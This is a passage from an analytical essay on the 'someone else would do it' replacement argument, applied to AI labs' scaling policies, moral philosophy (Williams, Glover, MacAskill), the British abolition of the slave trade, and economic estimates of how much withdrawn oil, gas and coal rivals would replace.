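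The commitment applied whatever rivals did, with one exception that later widened. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, a footnote covered any frontier developer that had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

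In February 2026, Anthropic moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, for example, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal or misuse the model. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its internal work and published risk reports, but does not guarantee that the model will be safe.

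Anthropic said it gave up the promise because of a "collective action problem". It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on the expectation that a careless developer would replace it.

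In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Tests were too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Washington had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company: the research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That last point is serious, but under the original policy, being unable to make a model safe was the reason to pause. It justifies dropping the pause only if others would carry on, so this argument also depends mostly on the replacement claim.

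### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 still includes two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| State of the race | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
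| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A careless competitor is close, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

(It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay for it.)

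These are roughly the rules that a sincere believer in the replacement claim would write. If no rival is close, the replacement share is low, at least for a while, and if all the rivals are careful, there is no conduct gap. The company stays free to build in the remaining case, a close race against a careless rival. The weak point is the standard of evidence. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and its promises bind only when the evidence is clear or strong, so it can keep building when it is unsure. Even when it is ahead, it does not have to delay if a competitor might soon catch up.

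The policy also requires Anthropic to put its replacement claim in writing and defend it, which PMI's managers never had to do for cigarettes. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry's systems is high, and goes ahead partly because rivals' systems pose the danger anyway, it must compare its protections with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to get regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve it.

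Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The April revision added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, though Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. Another revision let the trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) redefines "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The doubling test would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, however much the research depended on them. One of the triggers for a promised delay therefore applies in fewer cases. However, the company has since used its wider discretion. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic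 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it paused general releases that November.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its safeguards depend on its rivals'. It revised its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 to let it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

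The version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework issued that February was vaguer. It said that the company's measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that the company's adoption of them "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify what event would free the company from adopting the measures, or require the company to announce that decision.

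As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three, because it applies only after a rival has acted. But one careless company could release OpenAI from its usual standard, and OpenAI would then only have to do better than that company. If every developer adopted Google DeepMind's wording, each could wait for the others to go first.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics of version 3.0 charged that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Some recalled employees telling them many times that the policy bound the company. Others said people had relied on it when choosing jobs. One early sceptic, in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had called the company's presentation of the policy misleading, arguing that the text did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely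 to make one.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause even if other developers did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he says the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He had helped the evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR had even proposed an escape clause for careful developers whose rivals rushed ahead. A company using the clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone that language down.

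Karnofsky's better argument is that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standards in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or something close to it. The distortion is plausible, because a finding that a model was dangerous could have stopped the business. But if a company might skew its assessments to avoid a pause, outsiders have little reason to trust its judgement about when a pause is worthwhile, and version 3.0 leaves more to that judgement.

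Karnofsky also writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which seems inconsistent with the official reason for the change. He doubts that anything Anthropic did would make the rest of the industry slow down, and thinks that a company pausing alone, before it could prove the danger, would mostly look like it was crying wolf.

The critics seem largely right about the promise. Anthropic had reserved an exception for a rival that was passing a danger threshold without safeguards, or was about to. By its own account nothing like that had happened yet, so it rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. It did so openly and before the stricter requirements applied. Whether the new policy is worse for safety depends on how much Anthropic would achieve by pausing alone.

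### China as the replacer

American AI companies usually name China as the "someone worse" when they talk to governments. Altman wrote in the Washington Post in 2024 that the choice was between a democratic vision for AI and an authoritarian one. In February 2025, when Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, Hassabis and a colleague wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*, a statement from the same month, listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the issues the next summit should address. In March OpenAI, which was fighting copyright suits from authors and newspapers, told the White House that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work.

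Amodei has made this form of the claim most seriously. He wrote in September 2026 that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Who would replace a company that stopped depends on who else stops. If Anthropic alone stopped, the obvious replacements would be OpenAI and Google, and the United States would still have several frontier developers. China would become the replacement only if the American companies stopped together or their government made them stop. The argument that China would take over is therefore a reasonable objection to a national halt, but a poor defence of one company's decision to build.

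As with "ethical oil", the size of the conduct gap depends on the harm in question. The gap between a democracy and a dictatorship could be enormous if the worry is about who will hold power. If the worry is that developers will lose control of their systems, the gap depends on how careful each laboratory is, and nationality is a weaker guide to that.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the United States might no longer control it.

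In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) has since made the same objection to Amodei's slowdown plan that Amodei makes to a full stop. Amodei answers that democracies can slow down together without giving up the American lead, which he wants export controls to protect. That is coherent, but it limits what the China version of the replacement claim can justify. If the lead is a year, American developers can collectively spend several more months on safety and still be ahead. China also becomes a weaker reason not to slow down as export controls become more effective.

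Anthropic has also called for a verifiable way for developers to slow or pause together, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the proposal would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, which in practice means the United States and China. It also describes the proposal as part of a broader Anthropic strategy that includes defence work. A Chinese laboratory could give the same reason for refusing to stop alone, arguing that the Americans would take its place, and could quote Amodei on their intention to stay ahead.

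## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do it

A Chinese laboratory and an American one can each claim that if it stopped building frontier AI, the other would carelessly take its place, and both may be right. Whether that would justify building it is a moral question. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly using examples about chemists and weapons.

### George and the weapons laboratory

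The best-known example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a book he co-wrote in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he says that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there and the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

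This is the strong form of the replacement claim. Williams stipulates that the replacement share is 1 and that the replacer is worse. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results, George should take the job. Williams doubts that this is the right answer.

Williams pairs George with Jim, a visitor to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other one. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objects that the theory makes this answer look obvious and leaves out the idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way that they are not responsible for anyone else's.

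Williams connects this idea with integrity, by which he means more than honesty. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing chemical warfare is one of George's. A utilitarian asks George to treat that commitment as an unpleasant feeling, weigh it against everything else and drop it if it is outweighed. Williams thinks that someone who could do this would have lost his integrity in the most literal sense.

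Williams gives no rule for telling the two cases apart, but they differ in ways that matter. The captives are begging Jim to accept, and his part would be over in a minute. George would be doing the work for years, and none of the people the weapons might kill have asked him to. Companies that make the replacement claim are usually closer to George's position than to Jim's.

A utilitarian who wants George to refuse might appeal to indirect effects, such as his guilt or the example he would set. Williams distrusts this argument because, if taking the job has better consequences overall, the guilt is irrational by the utilitarian's own standard and should count for little or nothing. He adds that George is too obscure for his example to matter, and that other chemists have probably made up their minds. The objection about George's example would not apply to Philip Morris International or Anthropic,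 because rivals watch what they do.

### Glover's limits on the excuse

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, thought that results were what mattered, but still argued that the excuse "someone else would do it" usually fails. Glover (1975) points out in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* that someone will always come forward to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber, so the excuse, if it were enough, would defend almost anything.

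Glover separates the claim that my act makes only a tiny difference from the claim that it makes none. He argues against the first with a story, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces in part. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. The next week the bandits have qualms, but they notice that each plate holds a hundred beans and that the pleasure of one bean is "below the discrimination threshold", or too small to notice. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers lose all 10,000 beans, just as before, but this time no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager.

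Glover draws a principle of divisibility from this. Where harm is a matter of degree, each person's contribution counts as a fraction of the total. If a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. The principle does not apply to sharp thresholds, such as in an election, where a vote has no effect on who wins unless it decides the result. Glover is also inclined to excuse someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage when everyone else is saving electricity, because the total harm never becomes noticeable.

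Divisibility is a good answer to a coal company that calls its own emissions too small to matter, but not to the replacement claim, because if one bandit leaves a bean and another eats it, the villager is no better off.

Glover assesses the claim that the act makes no difference at all by looking at the other effects of taking a job in weapons research. A chemist who turns it down can look for useful work that the other applicants may have had no interest in doing. Refusing on principle slightly lowers the standing of weapons research and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to lie for years, and he may find it hard to keep the lying out of the rest of his life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale weakens confidence and leads to more sales. Glover thought that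 acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

These considerations are much the same as the side effects of staying that are included in the break-even calculation, and Glover accepts that they can favour either taking or refusing the job. They might favour taking it for an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects. Glover would then accept the excuse, but only after counting all the consequences.

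### MacAskill's conditions

William MacAskill, who co-founded the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses the replacement claim to recommend some jobs in harmful industries. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. If the next candidate would have saved nine, her work saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer so that she can give away most of a large salary. He reasons that she adds no emissions, because another engineer would have done the same work, and that her donations are a clear gain.

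The argument requires that Sophie normally do no more harm than the person she displaces would have done. If the same people would suffer either way, she makes nobody worse off, and MacAskill compares her to Jim. If she changes who gets hurt, as a speculator in wheat might, the harm must be an unintended side effect. The good she does must also be much greater than the harm if she does at least as much harm as her replacement would. MacAskill thinks, for example, that it would be wrong to bomb a factory and kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

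MacAskill also requires that the job not violate the person's deepest commitments, unless those rest on a mistake. For the sake of argument, he grants that Williams is right about George. He excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing, guarding a concentration camp and dealing drugs. So his version of the argument would not excuse drug dealers, after whom critics named the coal exporters' defence.

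MacAskill's main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A company that followed his example would make fewer cigarettes or weaker AI models than its rivals. Amodei, by contrast, holds that a careful company has the most influence when it is ahead. MacAskill was also writing about employees, who fill posts that would exist without them, whereas a founder adds a new competitor.

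Even for employees, the subtraction is too simple. In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012), the other co-founder of 80,000 Hours, points out that replacement sets off a chain. If George takes the job, his keen rival still needs work and may find it in another weapons laboratory. If George refuses, the rival leaves a vacancy somewhere else. What George changes depends on the whole chain, and the older chemist described only its first link. 80,000 Hours later became more cautious about the idea. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advised readers to challenge anyone who used replaceability to argue that a job has little impact, because that conclusion needs much more detailed analysis.

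A reply to MacAskill on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog cites a man named Allen, who had worked on Wall Street for over thirty years. Allen asked how much the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." The reply adds that a donor can feel wholly responsible for the good his money does, but feels less responsible for the harm because he shares the blame with a whole industry.

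MacAskill could reply that each trader was still replaceable. But if each of them was, subtracting what a replacement would have done implies that each caused nothing, although together they helped to cause a financial crisis. A trader can use this method to work out what would change if he left, but it is a poor way to decide who is to blame.

### Complicity and clean hands

Complicity fills that gap, because people are responsible for joining in a wrong whether or not the others needed them. A court will convict a getaway driver even if the gang had a second driver waiting, and the first driver is no less guilty for being replaceable.

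However, someone who is complicit in a harm may still be right to take part. Schindler helped to supply the German army, and few people wish he had fled instead. But the existence of a replacer cannot make the incumbent innocent. An incumbent with a good reason to continue still seems to owe something for its part in the harm, such as working to end the practice and checking that someone would still replace it.

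The main objection to refusing is that it may only keep the refuser's hands clean. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover replies that other people will probably suffer for the refuser's purity. He cites a story in Dostoevsky in which an angel is using an onion to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire, but she kicks away the sinners clinging to her and the onion breaks. Glover thinks we can admire people who refuse on principle and still believe they chose wrongly. People make similar charges in the 2026 dispute over whether an AI company should stop alone or its staff should quit.

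The objection that refusing is self-indulgent depends on which form of the replacement claim is true. If stopping would change nothing, as the weak form holds, refusing would harm only the refuser and his dependants, and even a modest moral reason against taking part may be enough to justify it. Tobacco executives have mostly used the weak form, so they cannot call stopping self-indulgent.

Under the strong form of the claim, stopping harms other people, and the amount of harm matters. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. If Australian coal is about 1% cleaner than other coal, the figure put to Albanese, then stopping exports would raise emissions by about 1% of what the exported coal emits, assuming other coal fully replaced it. A country might reasonably accept that increase in order not to take part.

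### If everyone reasoned this way

Another common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like this. Glover did not think this reply worked. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But George can ask what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally able one would otherwise take it. Little would change, which is what George said about his own case.

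Gertrude Ezorsky and J. H. Sobel proposed limits on how much of other people's behaviour the description of an act may include. The test then gives different answers, but some of them are dangerous. A state might disarm because it would be good if every state did, find that it was the only one, and be destroyed. Glover advises forgetting the test until someone finds a version without this fault.

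Asking whether someone else would do it is more useful for finding out why they would. Suppose two companies would each stop if they were sure the other would. Each can truthfully say that its rival will carry on, but only because the rival is saying the same about it. An agreement that let each check that the other had stopped would remove that excuse. If one would go on regardless, the other needs a law or some other pressure to stop its rival.

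### "France, it is said, will take up the trade"

British politicians argued over the replacement claim long before philosophers did. On 2 April 1792, William Wilberforce moved in the House of Commons that Britain should abolish its slave trade, and William Pitt, the prime minister, spoke in support. According to a transcript of their speeches, Pitt described his opponents as saying that they were friends to humanity, but that the French and the Dutch would not abolish the trade, so Britain should wait for them.

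Pitt first disputed the facts. He said France was unlikely to take over the trade, because Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had taken three-quarters of the slaves the French colonies required, and a slave revolt had broken out there the year before. The Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish would need at least £1.5 million to buy the 30,000 to 40,000 people involved. If they took the money from other trades, British merchants could move into those. He also expected smugglers to bring few slaves into the British islands, because they would face extra costs and risks.

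But Pitt's case did not depend on these forecasts. If the trade was even a thousandth part as criminal as he believed, Britain should give it up "even though it should be retained by other countries". He asked how the evil could ever end if every nation waited for the rest. He said other nations could use the excuse that others would continue the trade with more justice than Britain, which was the most deeply involved. If they cited Britain's example, it would have to answer for their crimes as well as its own.

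The House inserted the word "gradually" and passed the motion by 230 votes to 85. Wilberforce thought the amendment was a ploy to delay abolition indefinitely, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. The objection persisted until then. The contents list in Project Gutenberg's edition of a book Wilberforce published that year includes a section on the claim that foreign nations would carry on the trade if Britain gave it up.

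Pitt was too optimistic about the other nations. Voyage records compiled by historians show that the Atlantic slave trade fell for some years after 1807 and then recovered. Ships under Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish flags carried very large numbers of people to Brazil and Cuba, and French traders returned after the Napoleonic wars.

These records do not show how many people those ships would have carried if Britain had stayed in the trade, so they cannot be used to calculate the replacement share. Portuguese and Brazilian traders were already supplying Brazil on a large scale, so they would have done much of their post-1807 trading anyway. Some of it was probably replacement, since fewer buyers on the African coast meant lower prices for those who remained. But the British colonies had stopped importing captives, which removed part of the old demand.

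Even if others had replaced the whole British slave trade, few people would now say that Britain should have continued it. One reason is that Britain would have been complicit. Another is that the trade fails MacAskill's conditions, because capturing and selling people was the business itself, not a side effect. Coal mining and AI development differ in that respect, so the example does not show that the excuse fails for them too.

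Britain's abolition of the slave trade does support Glover's point about campaigning without hypocrisy. Besides setting an example, abolitionists sought the agreement of other countries. The contents list of a history by the campaigner Thomas Clarkson, available from Project Gutenberg, includes an 1806 address asking the King to negotiate with foreign powers for that agreement. After 1807 Britain pressed other governments for treaties and sent warships after slave ships. Both would have been hard to justify while its own merchants led the trade.

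The patrols had faults. Global Grey's edition of Clarkson's *The History of the Rise* contains a complaint that the navy paid crews a bounty for every slave found on board, which rewarded them for capturing ships after they had loaded. The traffic to Brazil ended only in the early 1850s, after British warships began seizing ships in Brazilian harbours, and the traffic to Cuba lasted into the 1860s. Britain's decision to stop first probably helped to end the rest of the trade, but ending it took half a century and the world's largest navy.

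## Economic models of how much oil and coal would be replaced

The replacement share is as hard to observe in the oil market as it was in the slave trade. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* that if a well in New Mexico closes and a company on another continent pumps a little more, nobody can trace one change to the other. Economists instead estimate the share from how buyers and sellers have responded to price changes.

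### Why rivals usually replace only part

When a producer withdraws oil, buyers compete for what is left and the price rises. The higher price lets rivals drill wells that were previously unprofitable. Some buyers use less oil by driving less or switching to a more efficient or electric car. The price stops rising when rivals' extra output plus the drop in buyers' use equals the withdrawn oil. Economists call the part that rivals replace "leakage".

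Two numbers determine the split. The supply elasticity, S, is the percentage by which rivals raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change their consumption. It is negative, because they buy less, so let D stand for its size without the minus sign. For a small producer, the replacement share is about

r = S/(S + D).

Suppose S is 0.6, D is 0.3, and a producer withdraws 0.9% of the world's oil. The price then rises by 1%, so rivals add 0.6% and buyers use 0.3% less. Rivals have replaced two-thirds of the withdrawn oil, so each barrel withheld cuts world consumption by a third of a barrel. Stopping then increases total harm only if the rivals' oil does over 50% more harm per barrel than the oil it replaces.

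Rivals fully replace lost supply only if buyers ignore the price or the rivals can supply any amount at the same cost. Street drug dealing is close to the second case because, as The Conversation explains, it takes little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so there is always another recruit. Mines and oilfields, by contrast, vary widely in cost, and a mine that replaces a closed one is usually profitable only at a higher price.

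When a large producer cuts output, rivals replace less of it because they are a smaller part of the market. If rivals hold 60% of the market, then with the same elasticities a 1% price rise increases supply by 0.36% instead of 0.6%, and rivals replace about 55% of each lost unit. Queensland, which supplies two-fifths of metallurgical coal exports, is closer to this case than Norway, which pumps about 2% of the world's oil.

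### How much dirtier the replacer would have to be

It is very hard to find an oil producer whose barrels cause 50% more emissions than the ones they would replace, because most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it. Prest and colleagues used data on 586 oil and gas fields that supply two-thirds of the world's output, and found that end use accounted for about 75% of emissions on average. From extraction through end use, the average barrel emitted 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, a European barrel 480 and a barrel from the Canadian oil sands 650. So even if the oil sands alone replaced European oil, emissions per barrel would be only about 35% higher.

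The ranking depends partly on the period over which methane's warming is counted, because methane warms the planet strongly but does not last long in the air. Over 100 years, oil from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico is about average. Over 20 years, its figure is 680 kilograms, which is nearly as high as that of the oil sands but only 31% above the European figure over the same period.

The threshold is easier to reach for other harms. Defenders of "ethical oil" worry about who gets the money, and their case is stronger because withdrawing oil raises its price. With the elasticities above, rivals earn about $1.78 more for every dollar's worth of oil the incumbent withdraws. Of that, 67 cents comes from the extra barrels and the rest from the higher price of oil they were already selling. Some of those rivals are democracies, but anyone concerned mainly about the income of oil-rich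 dictators has reason to hesitate before closing a Canadian or Norwegian field.

### Estimates for oil

Prest and colleagues averaged published estimates of the long-run elasticities and got 0.42 for supply, from nine studies, and 0.33 for demand, from 21. These averages give a replacement share of 56%. Combining the highest supply estimate with the lowest demand estimate raises the share to 82%, and the opposite combination lowers it to 32%.

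To allow for this uncertainty, they ran 1.53 million simulations, each with elasticities and oilfields drawn at random. Withholding a barrel reduced world emissions in nearly 99% of them, typically by 40–50% of what the barrel would have emitted. Emissions rose only in unusual cases where the withheld oil was clean, the oil replacing it was much dirtier, and the replacement share was generally above 75%.

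The 99% figure reflects the spread of existing studies, so it would not account for any error they share and is not the probability that stopping helps. The nine supply studies are a small sample, and the same economist, Stephen Brown, worked on at least three of them.

The main academic estimate for Norway comes from *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, by Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014; published in *The Energy Journal* in 2017). They set both elasticities at 0.5 and modelled OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, as a producer that adjusts its output to maximise its income. They estimate that for each tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway withholds, extra oil from other producers adds 0.55 tonnes of emissions, and buyers switching to coal and gas add another 0.09. Emissions from extraction rise abroad by only about 0.01 tonnes more than they fall in Norway.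 World emissions therefore fall by 0.35 tonnes.

The study found that the cheapest way for Norway to cut world emissions by five million tonnes a year through action at home was to get about two-thirds of the cut from pumping less oil and one-third from using less. This was true even though cutting production loses 65% of its effect. Norwegian oil output would need to fall by about 3%, mostly at ageing fields that made little profit. Relying on lower consumption alone would more than double the cost.

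With funding from Friends of the Earth, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) modelled what would happen if the United States stopped issuing and renewing leases for fossil fuel extraction on federal land and in federal waters. They estimated that this would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 280 million tons a year by 2030, or about 5% of American emissions (SEI 2018). Erickson said that each barrel left undeveloped would cut world consumption by about half a barrel. SEI also criticised federal environmental reviews, which often simply assumed that other sources would fully replace the lost production. Courts have since examined that assumption.

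### Rystad against Vista

The best case for the strong form comes from Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy. Its 2021 study for the Norwegian oil industry's trade body concluded that cutting the country's oil and gas output would raise emissions. The oil ministry then commissioned Rystad Energy's *Netto klimagassutslipp fra økt olje- og gassproduksjon på norsk sokkel* (2023), on the net emissions from increased production. Four environmental groups commissioned a rival study from another consultancy, Vista Analyse. That study, *Norsk olje, globale utslipp* (Riekeles, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion.

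Both studies ask what happens if Norway pumps an extra barrel. The table turns their results round to show the effect of withholding one.

| Estimate | Oil withheld | Share replaced | World emissions per barrel withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prest and colleagues | World average | 57% | Fall by 220 kg |
| Fæhn and colleagues | Norwegian | 55% | Fall by about 150 kg |
| Riekeles | Norwegian | 73% | Fall by 47 kg |
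| Rystad Energy | Norwegian | 90% | Rise by 26 kg |

Rystad Energy calculated its figure in three steps. If an extra Norwegian barrel raises world consumption by a tenth of a barrel, burning that tenth adds 42 kilograms of emissions. Cheaper oil keeps some drivers from switching to electric cars, which saves 16 kilograms at power stations. Producing and processing the Norwegian barrel adds 22 kilograms, but the 0.9 barrels it displaces would have added 74. The net effect is a reduction of 26 kilograms.

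Rystad assumed that new Norwegian platforms would run on electricity from the shore, and that their oil would displace costly barrels with high emissions. These assumptions make the conduct gap wider than the one between average Norwegian and average foreign oil. Including combustion, the displaced barrel emits about 14% more than the Norwegian one, which puts the break-even share at 88%. Including emissions from the electricity for the extra electric cars lowers it to about 82%. Rystad's replacement share is 90%, so the strong form of the replacement claim is true on its figures.

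If all of Rystad's emission figures stay the same and only the replacement share changes to Vista's 73%, an extra Norwegian barrel raises emissions by about 32 kilograms instead of lowering them by 26. The replacement share therefore accounts for about 58 of the 73 kilograms between the Rystad and Vista results. The rest comes from different assumptions about what other energy the oil displaces and how clean foreign producers will become. With the 56% share from Prest and colleagues' average elasticities, the same calculation gives an increase of about 89 kilograms.

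Rystad's 90% estimate comes from a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.11. Its supply elasticity is nearly twice the highest of the nine estimates Prest and colleagues collected, and its demand elasticity is slightly below the lowest of their 21. Riekeles took a demand elasticity of 0.26 from a review of 75 papers. He notes that Rystad's long-run demand elasticity is lower than much of the research finds even for the very short run, before drivers have had time to change their cars.

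Bård Harstad, an economist at Stanford, criticised both of Rystad's numbers in *Sakkyndig erklæring* (2025), an expert statement for a lawsuit that Greenpeace and a youth group brought against the Norwegian state. He could not tell where the supply elasticity of 1 came from. It was the highest value in the chart that Rystad cited, and the curves seemed to fall over longer periods. Harstad also cited a finding that consumers respond sixteen times as strongly in the long run as in the short run, but that study was about electricity in California, so it is weak evidence about oil.

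Rystad replies that both sides of the market become more flexible with time, so the replacement share barely changes. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why supply should be nine times as elastic as demand. A better defence is that the past may be a poor guide to the 2030s. If demand for oil falls, many fields with similar costs will sit idle, and a small price rise could bring many of them back into production. Prest and colleagues accept that electric cars will probably make supply more elastic in this way. But electric cars also give drivers an alternative to petrol, which makes demand more elastic, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

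The two consultancies differ most about what would happen if the world limited warming to 1.5°C. Rystad assumes that regulation would then fix demand, so the price of oil would no longer affect how much people use. Under that assumption, other producers would replace all the oil Norway stopped producing, and only the difference in production emissions would matter. Riekeles calls this assumption highly unusual and estimates that an extra barrel would add 90 kilograms of emissions. Rystad's assumption would make sense if every country had a binding cap on its emissions, but the caps would then also cover oil production, so Norway's cleaner platforms would no longer reduce the world total.

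Rystad's estimate for oil therefore looks like an outlier, and the strong form of the replacement claim depends on it. Riekeles told the Norwegian court that he and Rystad disagreed about the numbers, not the method. Riekeles (2024) added that gross emissions may be the better measure of a producer's responsibility, since nobody takes responsibility for the emissions displaced. This argument is close to the philosophers' point about complicity.

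Vista's client in 2023 had an interest in the answer, as did Rystad's. Vista has since worked for the other side too, assessing one oilfield for Equinor in *Forbrenningsutslipp fra Breidablikk* (Hoel-Holt, Riekeles and Svartsund, 2024) and three for ConocoPhillips in *Netto forbrenningsutslipp fra Albuskjell, Vest Ekofisk og Tommeliten Gamma* (Hoel-Holt, Sandaker and Svartsund, 2025). DNV (2025), another consultancy, assessed the same three fields using a method the energy ministry had proposed that year. A common method should make it harder for a company to choose elasticities that suit its project, though the results then depend heavily on which elasticities the ministry chooses.

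### Gas and coal

The replacement claim is stronger for Norwegian gas than for Norwegian oil. Rystad and Vista agree that rivals would replace about 77% of the gas, but they disagree about what buyers would use instead of the other 23%. Rystad assumes that extra gas used in power stations displaces 70% coal and 30% renewable energy. It also expects piped Norwegian gas to displace liquefied gas, which takes a lot of energy to chill and ship. On those assumptions, extra gas equivalent to a barrel of oil cuts emissions by 123 kilograms.

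Riekeles found little justification for the 70% figure. He relied on studies of how power markets in various countries had responded to prices, which showed gas displacing much less coal. He also counted liquids such as propane, which come up with the gas and which Rystad left out. His result was an increase of 6 kilograms, which is tiny compared with the roughly 370 kilograms released by burning the gas. Fæhn and colleagues did not consider cuts in Norwegian gas output as a policy, because it was unclear whether such cuts would raise or lower world emissions. As coal plants close, Norwegian gas will increasingly compete with wind and solar power, which will make it harder to defend on these grounds.

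For Australian coal, the arguments for partial replacement are mostly qualitative. The Conversation points out that Australia's metallurgical coal mines are among the cheapest to run, so the mines that replaced them would need a higher coal price, and steelmakers would buy less. Most of the world's banks and insurers also refuse to back new coal projects, which makes it harder for rivals to expand.

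The modelling of coal is less favourable to a unilateral stop. In 2018 the economists Philipp Richter, Roman Mendelevitch and Frank Jotzo simulated the world market for thermal coal. They found that an Australian export tax would have little effect on world emissions, because other exporters would make up for the lost volume, but that a joint tax by the major exporters would cut emissions significantly. This is good support for the weak form as an approximation, but it doesn't establish the strong form. If rivals replaced 95% of the withheld coal with coal that was 1% dirtier, stopping would still cut emissions by about 4% of what the withheld coal would have emitted.

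### What the models leave out

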